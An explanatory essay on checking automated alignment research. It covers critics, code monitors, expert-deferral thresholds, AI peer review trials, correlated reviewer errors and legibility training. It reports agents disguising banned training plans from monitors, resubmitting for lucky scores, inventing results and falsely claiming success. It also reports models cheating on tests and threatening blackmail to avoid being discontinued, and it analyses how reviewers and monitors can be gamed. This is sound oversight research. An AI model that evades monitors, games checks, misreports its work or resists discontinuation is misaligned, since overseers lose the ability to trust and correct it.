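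It is easier to defend the narrower claim that checking a reported flaw is faster than finding it. If someone tells a programmer which input makes a program fail and which line is at fault, the programmer can check this much faster than they could have found the bug. Leike hoped that AI assistants could point out flaws in research in the same way, leaving people to confirm them. But people would then depend on the assistant to find the flaws. If it reports none, the work may be sound or the assistant may have missed something.

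### Training a critic to help a weaker judge

Critic training tries to make models better at pointing out flaws. It works as follows:

1. A strong model reads a piece of work and writes a critique of it.
2. A weaker judge, which may be a person, reads the work and the critique and gives a verdict.
3. Training rewards the strong model if the critique helped the judge.

The third step is the difficult one because developers have to decide which critiques count as helpful. If they know the right verdict, they can reward critiques that lead the judge to it. Otherwise, they can only reward critiques that the judge finds convincing, and the critic may learn to argue persuasively for flaws that don't exist.

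Researchers can obtain correct verdicts by planting flaws themselves. Leike proposed taking a real answer from a model, introducing a subtle flaw, and showing each evaluator either the original or the altered version at random. Only some evaluators get AI help, so researchers can measure how much it improves detection. His team had already tried a version of this with text summaries. People found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model, though he described the effect as still fairly subtle.

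Planted flaws have their own problems. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might detect the tampering instead of the flaw, for example because the altered passage is written in a slightly different style. Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. An AI assistant might also be good at guessing what kind of flaw an AI would plant, which would make it look more useful than it would be for finding natural mistakes.

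Critic training, one of the four baselines that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand in the April 2026 experiment, recovered less than a quarter of the gap on the chat data. This is only weak evidence against the method, because the small Qwen model that acted as the judge may have been unable to follow a good critique.

Leike wanted to apply the idea repeatedly. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone. They would then train a second assistant on harder tasks with the first one's help, and so on. He saw the main difficulty as knowing when to trust an assistant, since its work soon becomes too hard for people to check directly. A model might also learn which tasks its overseers cannot check and behave differently on those.

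### Checks inside a research loop

Agents in the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures had to pass several automated checks before anyone scored their work. Chen and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Before training a model, an agent writes a "mini-paper" about its method. It covers the motivation, at least five earlier references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results.
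2. The system freezes the mini-paper, so that the agent has to use the same text when it later posts its score.
3. A monitor reads the code itself and rejects any method that breaks the study's rules on training data, for example by using benchmark questions.
4. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper. It rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the experiment.
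5. Approval applies only to that exact version of the code. If the agent edits it, the monitors have to approve it again, and the evaluator won't score unapproved code.

The mini-paper resembles preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before collecting data. An agent can't invent a rationale for its method after seeing its score. The mini-papers also help people, who couldn't learn about 1,601 methods by rerunning them. But freezing each paper doesn't reduce the role of luck in picking the best of about 150 methods.

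After the runs, the monitor scanned the full record of each agent's work for cheating, in parts because the records were too long to read at once. One of the agents it caught disguising a banned plan had written of its training data, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

Unlike the earlier monitors, the scan had access to the agents' reasoning as well as their code and papers. A monitor that is given only a plausible description may be unable to tell that the agent chose it as a cover story. The scan would lose this advantage if agents stopped writing down their intentions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and suggests training future agents to reason in ways that make cheating easier to spot.

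These checks are also much narrower than a research review. It is fairly clear-cut whether a program reads a benchmark file or whether a paper describes the code accurately. Neither monitor had to assess whether the benchmarks measured deception or whether the conclusions followed from the results. In open-ended research, agents also write up their own findings, so another monitor would have to compare the reported numbers with the experimental records. This could catch the invented results that Welleck found in many agents' papers.

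### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

If expert time is scarce, an automated reviewer could handle the clear cases and pass the rest to experts. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) works out when this is the best policy. The reviewer gives each result a score w between 0 and 1, and the system can then accept the result, reject it, or send it to an expert whose verdict counts as correct.

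Their theorem assumes that the cheap check is calibrated:

P(expert judges the result correct | w = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If the scores are calibrated, the expert would judge exactly 70% of the results with a score of 0.7 to be correct. Under this assumption, some policy with two thresholds is always optimal. It accepts results above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the expert.

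The reason is that each action has an expected cost that depends only on the score. Let an expert check cost 1, accepting a flawed result cost a, and rejecting a sound one cost b. The lowest expected cost for a result with score w is

min{1, a(1 − w), b·w}

where the three terms are the costs of asking the expert, accepting and rejecting. Suppose accepting a flawed result is as bad as paying for ten expert checks, and rejecting a sound one is as bad as paying for five. Accepting is cheaper than asking when 10(1 − w) is below 1, which means a score above 0.9. Rejecting is cheaper when 5w is below 1, which means a score below 0.2. The expert sees everything from 0.2 to 0.9.

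To be useful, a calibrated check also has to be sharp, meaning that it often gives scores near 0 or 1. If half of all results are sound, a check that scores every result 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but in this example it would send everything to the expert.

Calibration is hard to establish for research, because developers would need expert verdicts on many similar results. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also designed an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. It adjusts both thresholds as expert verdicts come in, to target error rates that the user chooses, and sends a small random share of the clear cases to the expert. Without these audits, a check that gave high scores to flawed work could keep doing so indefinitely, because nobody would look at the accepted results again.

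The researchers tested this on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. On Sudoku, checking every step with the strong verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 such checks, while the weaker verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems because the weaker verifier's scores were less decisive. On those problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 expert-level checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

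Research would be a much harder setting for the algorithm, because its error guarantee includes an allowance for chance that shrinks as the number of cases grows, and few research programmes produce even 1,000 comparable results. With 1,000 flawed results, audits of one clear case in ten and 95% confidence, the largest part of this allowance is about 30 percentage points. A target of accepting at most 5% of flawed results would then guarantee only a rate below roughly 35%, or slightly more with the smaller terms included. The guarantee is pessimistic, since error rates in the experiments settled near their targets.

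The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. A reviewer could meet its target overall while passing most of the flawed experiments on one topic, such as deception. And the method assumes that the expert is always right. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, sending a difficult case to an expert costs more, and the expert may make the same systematic error as the reviewer.

### Condensing a body of research

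Reviewing papers one at a time may still leave people with more sound papers than they can absorb. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose what they call "compactification":

1. Agents produce a large body of research.
2. An agent then writes a few entirely new papers meant to capture what the large body established.
3. A separate agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals.
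4. The accuracy of these predictions is the score, which developers can use to train agents to condense better.
5. People check the few new papers closely.

The proposal is untested. Suppose agents have written 200 papers, each answering a yes-or-no question, and the predicting agent gets 170 answers right after reading five new, condensed papers. It might have got 120 right from general knowledge alone, in which case the condensed papers would account for 50 of the 80 answers it could not otherwise get right. Developers would therefore need to test the agent without the condensed papers too.

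The advantage of the score is that nobody has to judge the quality of the summary, because a condensed set that leaves out important findings should produce worse predictions. If an agent instead picked the most important existing papers, people would have to trust its choice.

However, the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, and the old ones may be wrong. If 40 papers rely on a faulty honesty test, a condensed paper that repeats their conclusion will help the predictor match all 40. Condensing could still help people find the fault, since they would need to examine the test only once and would have more time to do it. But the condensed paper would have to describe the test in enough detail, and the score rewards that detail only if the predictor needs it.

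The two agents might also communicate in ways that people miss. If they come from the same model family, the predictor could infer a lot about the original results from a phrase that looks unremarkable to a person. Using a predictor from another family would reduce this risk, and people could also try making the predictions themselves.

People could still understand the methods that agents found in the April experiment. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

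### AI reviewers on real papers

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to the human reviews. Generating the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which was covered by credits donated by OpenAI.

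The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims and wrote a final version.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones at identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

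Respondents generally saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. A language model inserted one error at a time into the source files of papers accepted at the previous year's conference, and a judge model decided whether each review had identified the error. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

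| Type of planted error | Number | Single prompt (% caught) | Full system (% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3 | 67.3 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6 | 56.6 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6 | 75.5 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0 | 44.8 |
| All | 783 | 42.9 | 63.9 |

Splitting the review into stages clearly helped, but even the full system missed more than a third of the errors. It was weakest on significance, as survey respondents also found. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53.2% of the errors of significance, so the final review left out some of its findings.

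These rates measure only how many errors were caught, so they don't show how often the system objects to something sound. A reviewer that listed every conceivable weakness would catch many planted errors but wouldn't help much in deciding what to accept. The complaints that reviews were long and raised minor issues suggest that excessive criticism was a problem in practice.

The AAAI-26 reviews gave no scores or recommendations, so they can't show how often the system would have agreed with human decisions. Agreement would be an imperfect measure anyway. Human committees disagreed with each other on about a quarter of papers in the two NeurIPS experiments, and a reviewer that rejected everything would agree with about 69% of decisions at a conference that accepts about 31% of papers. The AI reviewers used by the agents in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance. They agreed with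 the experts both times, but any reviewer that never recommended acceptance would have done the same.

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to comment on reviews rather than papers at ICLR 2025. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. Within about an hour of submitting a selected review, most reviewers received private suggestions for making vague criticisms more specific, clearing up misunderstandings or removing unprofessional remarks.

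Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews that had taken up many of the suggestions, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people write clearer reviews, but not that it can tell sound papers from flawed ones. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the paper.

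Before its 2026 deadline, ICML let authors get feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, and did not show that feedback to reviewers. NeurIPS planned to randomly assign its 2026 reviewers to work without a language model, with one they could use freely, or with one that came with structured guidance. Both conferences left decisions on papers to people, so neither arrangement tests the automated gatekeeping that a large population of research agents would need.

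### Base rates and the flawed results that get through

The share of a reviewer's accepted results that are flawed depends on both its error rates and how many of the submitted results were sound. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of sound results and 20% of flawed ones, and reviews 1,000 results. If 500 of them are sound, it accepts 450 sound results and 100 flawed ones, so about 18% of the accepted results are flawed. If only 100 are sound, it accepts 90 sound results and 180 flawed ones, and the flawed share rises to about 67%.

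| | Half are sound | A tenth are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results accepted | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Flawed results accepted | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Flawed share of accepted results | 18% | 67% |

The reviewer is equally good in both cases. In general, if a share s of the results is sound, and the reviewer passes a share t of sound results and f of flawed ones, then

flawed share of accepted results = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + t·s]

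To keep this below 5% when half the results are sound, the reviewer could pass at most 4.7% of flawed results. When only a tenth are sound, it could pass at most 0.5% of flawed ones.

Nobody knows what share of AI agents' research is sound, and it will vary by task. It could easily be low, because agents can try large numbers of ideas with little effort. In Welleck's test, 84% of the agents' papers failed an integrity check. If the other 16% were all sound, 54% of the papers this reviewer accepted would be flawed.

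Developers can therefore trust a tested reviewer too much. They might measure its error rates on a balanced set of sound and flawed papers, where 18% of the papers it accepts are flawed, then use it on agents' work that is mostly flawed. To avoid this, they could estimate what fraction of the agents' work is flawed by having experts examine a random sample of it before any filtering.

### Optimising against the reviewer

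The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps passing 20% of flawed results. This may not hold once agents learn what gets accepted.

The simplest way for an agent to get more flawed results accepted is to submit them repeatedly. If it can submit a flawed result five times, and each review has an independent 20% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Almost every sound result would also pass within five attempts. If a tenth of the results are sound, the flawed share of accepted results would rise from 67% with one attempt to 86% with five. Real reviews of the same work would not be fully independent, but an agent could also reword its paper between attempts. The August agents had already resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a higher score by chance.

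Training agents to get approval has less predictable effects. Suppose that, of the 900 flawed results among the 1,000, the reviewer always catches 720 and always misses the other 180. If agents respond by fixing all 720, there will be 820 sound results, and the flawed share of accepted results will fall to 20%. If they instead learn to disguise those flaws, the reviewer will accept all 900 flawed results along with 90 sound ones, and the share will rise to 91%.

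A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see a large improvement in both cases, from 27% to 92% in the first and to 99% in the second. Retesting the reviewer on the old planted flaws would not help, because the reviewer would catch them as reliably as before. The developer would need experts to examine recently accepted work. For the same reason, developers should base planted flaws on the mistakes that agents currently make.

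Which outcome is more likely depends on whether fixing a flaw is easier than hiding it. Correcting a statistical test takes little effort. But if a whole project relies on a bad measure, fixing it may mean starting again, while writing a reassuring paragraph about the measure takes almost no effort.

Kiyani and colleagues' random audits offer some protection, since their guarantee holds even if submissions change in response to earlier decisions. If more flawed results start getting high scores, the audits will reveal some of them, and the algorithm will raise the threshold for acceptance. The expert then has more work, but the system doesn't become less reliable. This works only for flaws that the expert can recognise.

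Authors might also deliberately manipulate an AI reviewer by writing for it instead of for the paper's readers. Some AAAI-26 respondents worried that authors would tailor papers to suit AI reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing for a related problem by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find the errors with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error each review process misses.

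### Reviewers from the same model family

In the August study, the agents and the monitors that read their code were all Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor can still help when it is the same model as the agent, because it starts without the agent's long history of work on the idea, has different instructions and gains nothing from a high score. Greenblatt's experience with his faulty test questions also suggests that a model may recognise a flaw when asked about it, even if it hadn't mentioned the flaw before.

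A same-model reviewer is therefore most useful for catching careless mistakes, omissions and rule-breaking. Leike made the related point that a model should be capable of understanding a flaw planted by an equally strong model. But this reasoning doesn't apply to honest mistakes. If an agent misreads an experiment because of a gap in its knowledge, a copy of the agent will probably have the same gap.

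A second reviewer helps less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Suppose again that a tenth of results are sound, and that each must pass two reviewers with the same error rates as before. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 81 sound results and 36 flawed ones will pass, so the flawed share drops from 67% to 31%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, the flawed share stays at 67%.

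Reviewers might also favour work that resembles their own. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences to test whether AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers differently. It initially found what looked like such an effect, but a raw difference doesn't establish favouritism, because AI-assisted papers may differ from other papers in quality. The study also concerns language models in general, so it can't show whether a model favours work from its own family.

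Developers can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap by giving both the same 100 flawed papers. If each misses 20, both would miss about four of the same papers if their errors were independent. If they miss 18 of the same papers, the second reviewer catches only two that the first missed, and a less capable model from another family might be a better second reviewer even if it misses 30 on its own.

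## The argument that errors in automated research would go undetected

Reviewers who share an agent's blind spots add little protection. Bowkis and colleagues extend this worry to a whole programme of automated alignment research. They argue that even if the agents do not deliberately sabotage the research, the programme could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a dangerous model is safe, and the developer could deploy the model before anyone found the mistake.

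### The overall safety assessment

The argument concerns a developer that uses each generation of agents to help align the next, with people handing over more of the research each time. Each step ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so one that only cheats occasionally on a coding test doesn't count. The assessment might be a formal safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), a risk report or one person's judgement.

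The developer needs this estimate to be calibrated and to show a low risk. If it were calibrated, about one in a hundred models with an estimated 1% chance of scheming would be scheming. No developer will have a hundred such models to check the estimate against, so its calibration has to come from the quality of the reasoning behind it.

The plan could also fail because the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the second case the developer would at least know to stop. Bowkis and colleagues are interested in a different failure, where people think they have succeeded and haven't. Their argument goes like this:

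1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model would take harmful actions once deployed, so researchers have to collect indirect evidence and judge what it shows.
2. They then have to combine many pieces of this evidence, whose errors are related, into one estimate.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks, and agents that learn from human judgement will make systematic errors too.
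4. Reviewers will find these errors harder to catch in agents' work than in people's.
5. Other sciences correct their errors over time, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error might be a scheming model already in use.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The fifth step holds better for future models than for present ones. According to *Alignment is not solved*, several models from early 2025 cheated on coding tests, deceived people, or were willing to blackmail them to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic responded with some extra training data, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of what it calls agentic misalignment fell to practically zero. This trial and error worked because the company could still correct those failures after discovering them late. The argument applies once a single missed failure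 could be irreversible, and nobody knows which generation of models will be the first to pose that risk.

### Why reviewers might miss agents' errors

The fourth step matters because, without it, automated research would be no more misleading than human research. Bowkis and colleagues support this step with arguments and examples, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss each kind of error. They cite developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models often misbehave on hard tasks, but include only the cases that someone caught.

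One reason to expect hidden errors is that training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. If training removes as many errors of each kind as the reviewers caught, the next batch of papers will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The same reviewers will catch about 9 of these and miss about 41. The number of errors they catch has fallen by 82%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%.

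The research in this example has improved, so selecting for approval isn't harmful in itself. But a developer who judged progress by the errors found would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested for scheming. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that no human reviewer would check. This problem should shrink as reviewers learn what to look for, although each new generation of agents may make new kinds of mistakes.

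Correlated errors are harder to get used to. Human researchers at different institutions make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. This safeguard is weaker when the researchers are all copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about agents that invent their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve scores on it.

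The volume of research makes careful checking less likely. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten papers but only twelve minutes on each of 200. Unlike the other problems, the developer can partly control this one by slowing the agents down or having them condense their results.

Finally, a method for aligning very capable models might depend on arguments that people can't follow. It might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could then miss an error however much time they had.

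### Combining papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one generation of agents, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Nobody realises that all ten depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. The researchers give no figures, but an illustrative calculation shows how much this could matter.

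Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds after ten of them are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, having seen the papers, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false and that all ten papers are therefore uninformative. In that case the risk is still 50%, so the overall risk is

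0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, a hundred times the first estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it, because they do nothing about the 20%. A single paper that doubled the odds without relying on the theory would cut the risk to about 5%.

The reader has to estimate the 20% chance that the theory is false after seeing the results, because complete agreement can itself be a warning sign. Sound tests should occasionally give a bad result even for a safe model. Suppose the reader put the chance at 20% before opening the papers. If the theory is false, every paper comes out favourable whatever the model is like. If it is true, each paper comes out favourable 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for a scheming one. Ten favourable results out of ten would then raise the chance that the theory is false to about 82%, and the risk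 that the model is scheming to about 41%.

Real dependencies could be much harder to see. Three papers can be related even if no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins, then the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training, and if a new model learns to do so, those papers all fail together.

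Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts already use networks of linked probabilities to show which pieces of evidence depend on which. Such a network would easily account for the theory the ten papers share once someone had added it, but it wouldn't help with an assumption that nobody had noticed.

### The limits of generalisation and oversight

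If human feedback is unreliable on these tasks, developers could train agents on something easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the hard task the "true task" and the easier one the "training proxy". The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two seem closely related, since an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

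The proxy can be no better than the tests it uses. If the existing tests all miss one kind of dishonesty, an agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it. To find out whether skill at predicting results had carried over to designing experiments, developers would have to judge the experiments themselves, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place. Anthropic's plan to extend weak-to-strong methods to fuzzy research has the same problem, as do methods for training on questions without an answer key.

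Some people expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to improve fuzzy skills too, and models have become good at writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so this success shows little about tasks where human judgement fails.

Their objection is that developers can't confirm generalisation, even if an agent does learn excellent judgement from the proxy. Developers could gather partial evidence from research questions that experts have already settled, or develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over. But a safety assessment needs an estimate of how likely success is, and without such evidence or such a theory, developers could only guess.

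The other remedy is scalable oversight, which often works by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single point that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

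Putting the answers back together is also difficult. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, so one false step is enough to refute the conclusion. In the example of the ten papers, each step is correct, because each paper doubles the odds if the theory is true. The mistake is to multiply the results as if they were independent. A good debater could point out the shared theory, which would help, but the judge would still have to decide how likely the theory is to be false. If that probability were 2% instead of 20%, the risk would be about 1% instead of 10%.

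### Leike's replies

Jacob Pfau, one of the four researchers behind the paper, made an early version of the argument to Leike in a comment under *Alignment is not solved*. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern, but expected a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results and could change the agents' instructions to avoid any recurring errors they notice.

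This reply has some force, because correlation makes errors easier to fix as well as more widespread. A single change to their instructions may be enough to stop a thousand copies of one agent from misusing a statistical test, whereas someone would have to persuade each of a thousand human researchers. But someone has to notice the error first, and the argument is about errors that people tend to miss even when they look. People also have to know which results are important. In the example of the ten papers, no single result is decisive, and the theory behind them might not appear on anyone's list of results to check.

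In the essay, Leike argues that people will be able to understand a human-level automated researcher because alignment research is their own field. That should help them catch errors that any competent colleague would spot. But experts can share a false assumption for decades, as physicists did with the aether. Leike accepts that the problem changes once models do things that people no longer understand. He compares this to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

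Leike also thinks that most of the fuzzy judgements in research don't matter much. This is probably right, since many of them concern things like how to organise code or which results to plot. But it is hard to tell in advance which ones do matter. Suppose a project involves 200 such judgements, only four of them important, and an agent gets each important one wrong 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 19%. A reviewer who knew which four to check could reduce this considerably, but one who checked 20 at random would usually miss all four.

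Two of his other suggestions would help with particular kinds of error. One is to have agents replicate the most interesting findings many times. This protects well against lucky results, but ten replications that use the same faulty honesty test will all produce the same wrong result. The other is to train agents on examples of good judgement collected from alignment researchers, which Leike thinks could be enough to reach human level. These agents would presumably inherit the researchers' systematic errors. That may be acceptable if the same researchers would otherwise do the work themselves, though the agents would repeat the errors on a much larger scale.

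### Carlsmith's two distinctions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, was more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues were later. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate through experiments and predictions, from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Testing whether a training method reduces deception is empirical, while thinking through a new threat or an overall safety strategy is usually conceptual, at least until someone finds a way to test it.

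Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record of recognising progress. They have a much weaker record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, where disagreements can persist indefinitely. He therefore proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on scalable oversight, or study how models' behaviour generalises.

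This order of work is sensible and narrows the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues would count some of Carlsmith's empirical research as hard to supervise, because someone still has to decide what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Carlsmith would reply that biologists also interpret indirect evidence, and that they can test the new predictions their interpretations lead to. Alignment researchers can do the same, except when the prediction is about what a dangerous model would do given a real opportunity to cause harm.

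Carlsmith's reply is weakest on the final assessment. He says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect unnoticed correlations to do the most damage at that step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an AI system able to match the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances, so people could do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves. If he is right, agents would supply the experiments, but people would still have to find any correlations between them when putting the assessment together.

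He also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a physics textbook is accurate can read it, or can ask who wrote it and how others reviewed it. For AI systems, evidence about the process includes how a model behaves across many situations and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. This evidence matters more as the research gets harder to judge directly.

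Process-focused evidence could help in the example of the ten papers because it may not depend on the same theory. If a study of a model's internal workings also doubled the odds that the model was safe, it would be worth more than many further papers of the original kind. But people also have to produce and interpret this evidence, and by then they may be relying on agents for that. Evidence that an agent is honest also doesn't show that its judgement is good. An agent could sincerely try to write an accurate assessment and still overlook that the papers all depend on the same theory.

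Carlsmith also points out that many industries need ways to evaluate difficult AI work, so developers have strong commercial reasons to find them. For example, someone who wants agents to find new cancer treatments has to judge the agents' biology research. This gives some grounds for optimism, although he warns that automation of other sciences might come too late to help with alignment.

### "Alien science" and training for legibility

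Errors become even harder to find if people can't follow the research at all. Anthropic uses the term "alien science" for a future in which agents' ideas are much harder to verify, or contain flaws that people struggle to detect. Even valid results would be a problem, because people couldn't tell them from convincing mistakes.

Wen and colleagues already call a few methods from the April 2026 experiment, including Overlap Density, "alien". These methods are unfamiliar, but people can still understand them. Wen and colleagues also suggest, in one sentence, training agents for legibility, but they report no trial of it.

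People could still use some results that they didn't understand. If an incomprehensible training method kept working on new datasets and models, a developer would have good evidence that it worked. But if the result were an incomprehensible argument that a model isn't scheming, the developer would have no safe way to test the conclusion and would have to rely on the argument.

The idea of training for legibility is older than the April experiment. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained GPT-4-family models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. Two of the researchers, Kirchner and Leike, later worked on the April experiment. Their method alternates between two kinds of training:

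1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using a mixture of honest and deceptive solutions.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The next verifier trains on the new solutions as well, and the process repeats.

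The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from accepting solutions that merely look neat. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This transfer from a small model to people surprised the researchers, and it is the most encouraging result for legibility training. But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its errors had become subtler. Training an agent to convince a checker can therefore make its work easier or harder for people to check, depending on what the training rewards.

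Training for legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, it solved more problems but wrote solutions that people found hard to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the tax at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the other.

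Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a smaller verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but its training discourages it from making wrong answers convincing. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier method. The result shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but they didn't test whether it makes solutions easier for people to check.

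A translated solution may also give different reasons from the ones that led the solver to its answer. This is harmless in school mathematics, where a valid proof is enough. But in research, a reader often needs to know why an agent chose one experiment over another, and a tidy explanation written afterwards could hide a poor choice.

Both studies trained the verifier on problems with known answers. An agent learning to write legible safety assessments would have no such answers, so its developers might have to reward whatever convinced the verifier. That same pressure produced the sneaky prover's subtle errors. Researchers also disagree about what legibility means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work tested whether a weak checker could reject bad answers, while other work tested whether a person could follow the reasoning. It also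 warns that an explanation can be coherent at every point yet omit a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in.

Pfau raised a related problem about research taste in his exchange with Leike. Experienced researchers develop a sense of which projects are worthwhile, but they find it hard to put into words. An agent that had produced many papers' worth of work in a week might develop a similar sense that people could not share or check. Developers could let it direct the research anyway, or they could insist on reasons they understood and accept slower progress. Legibility training would make this choice easier only if the agent could express its real reasons in terms people understand.

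### Unequal speed-up

Slower progress on alignment would matter less if capabilities research slowed down by the same amount. That seems unlikely, because a larger share of capabilities research than of alignment research has a score that agents can improve without supervision.

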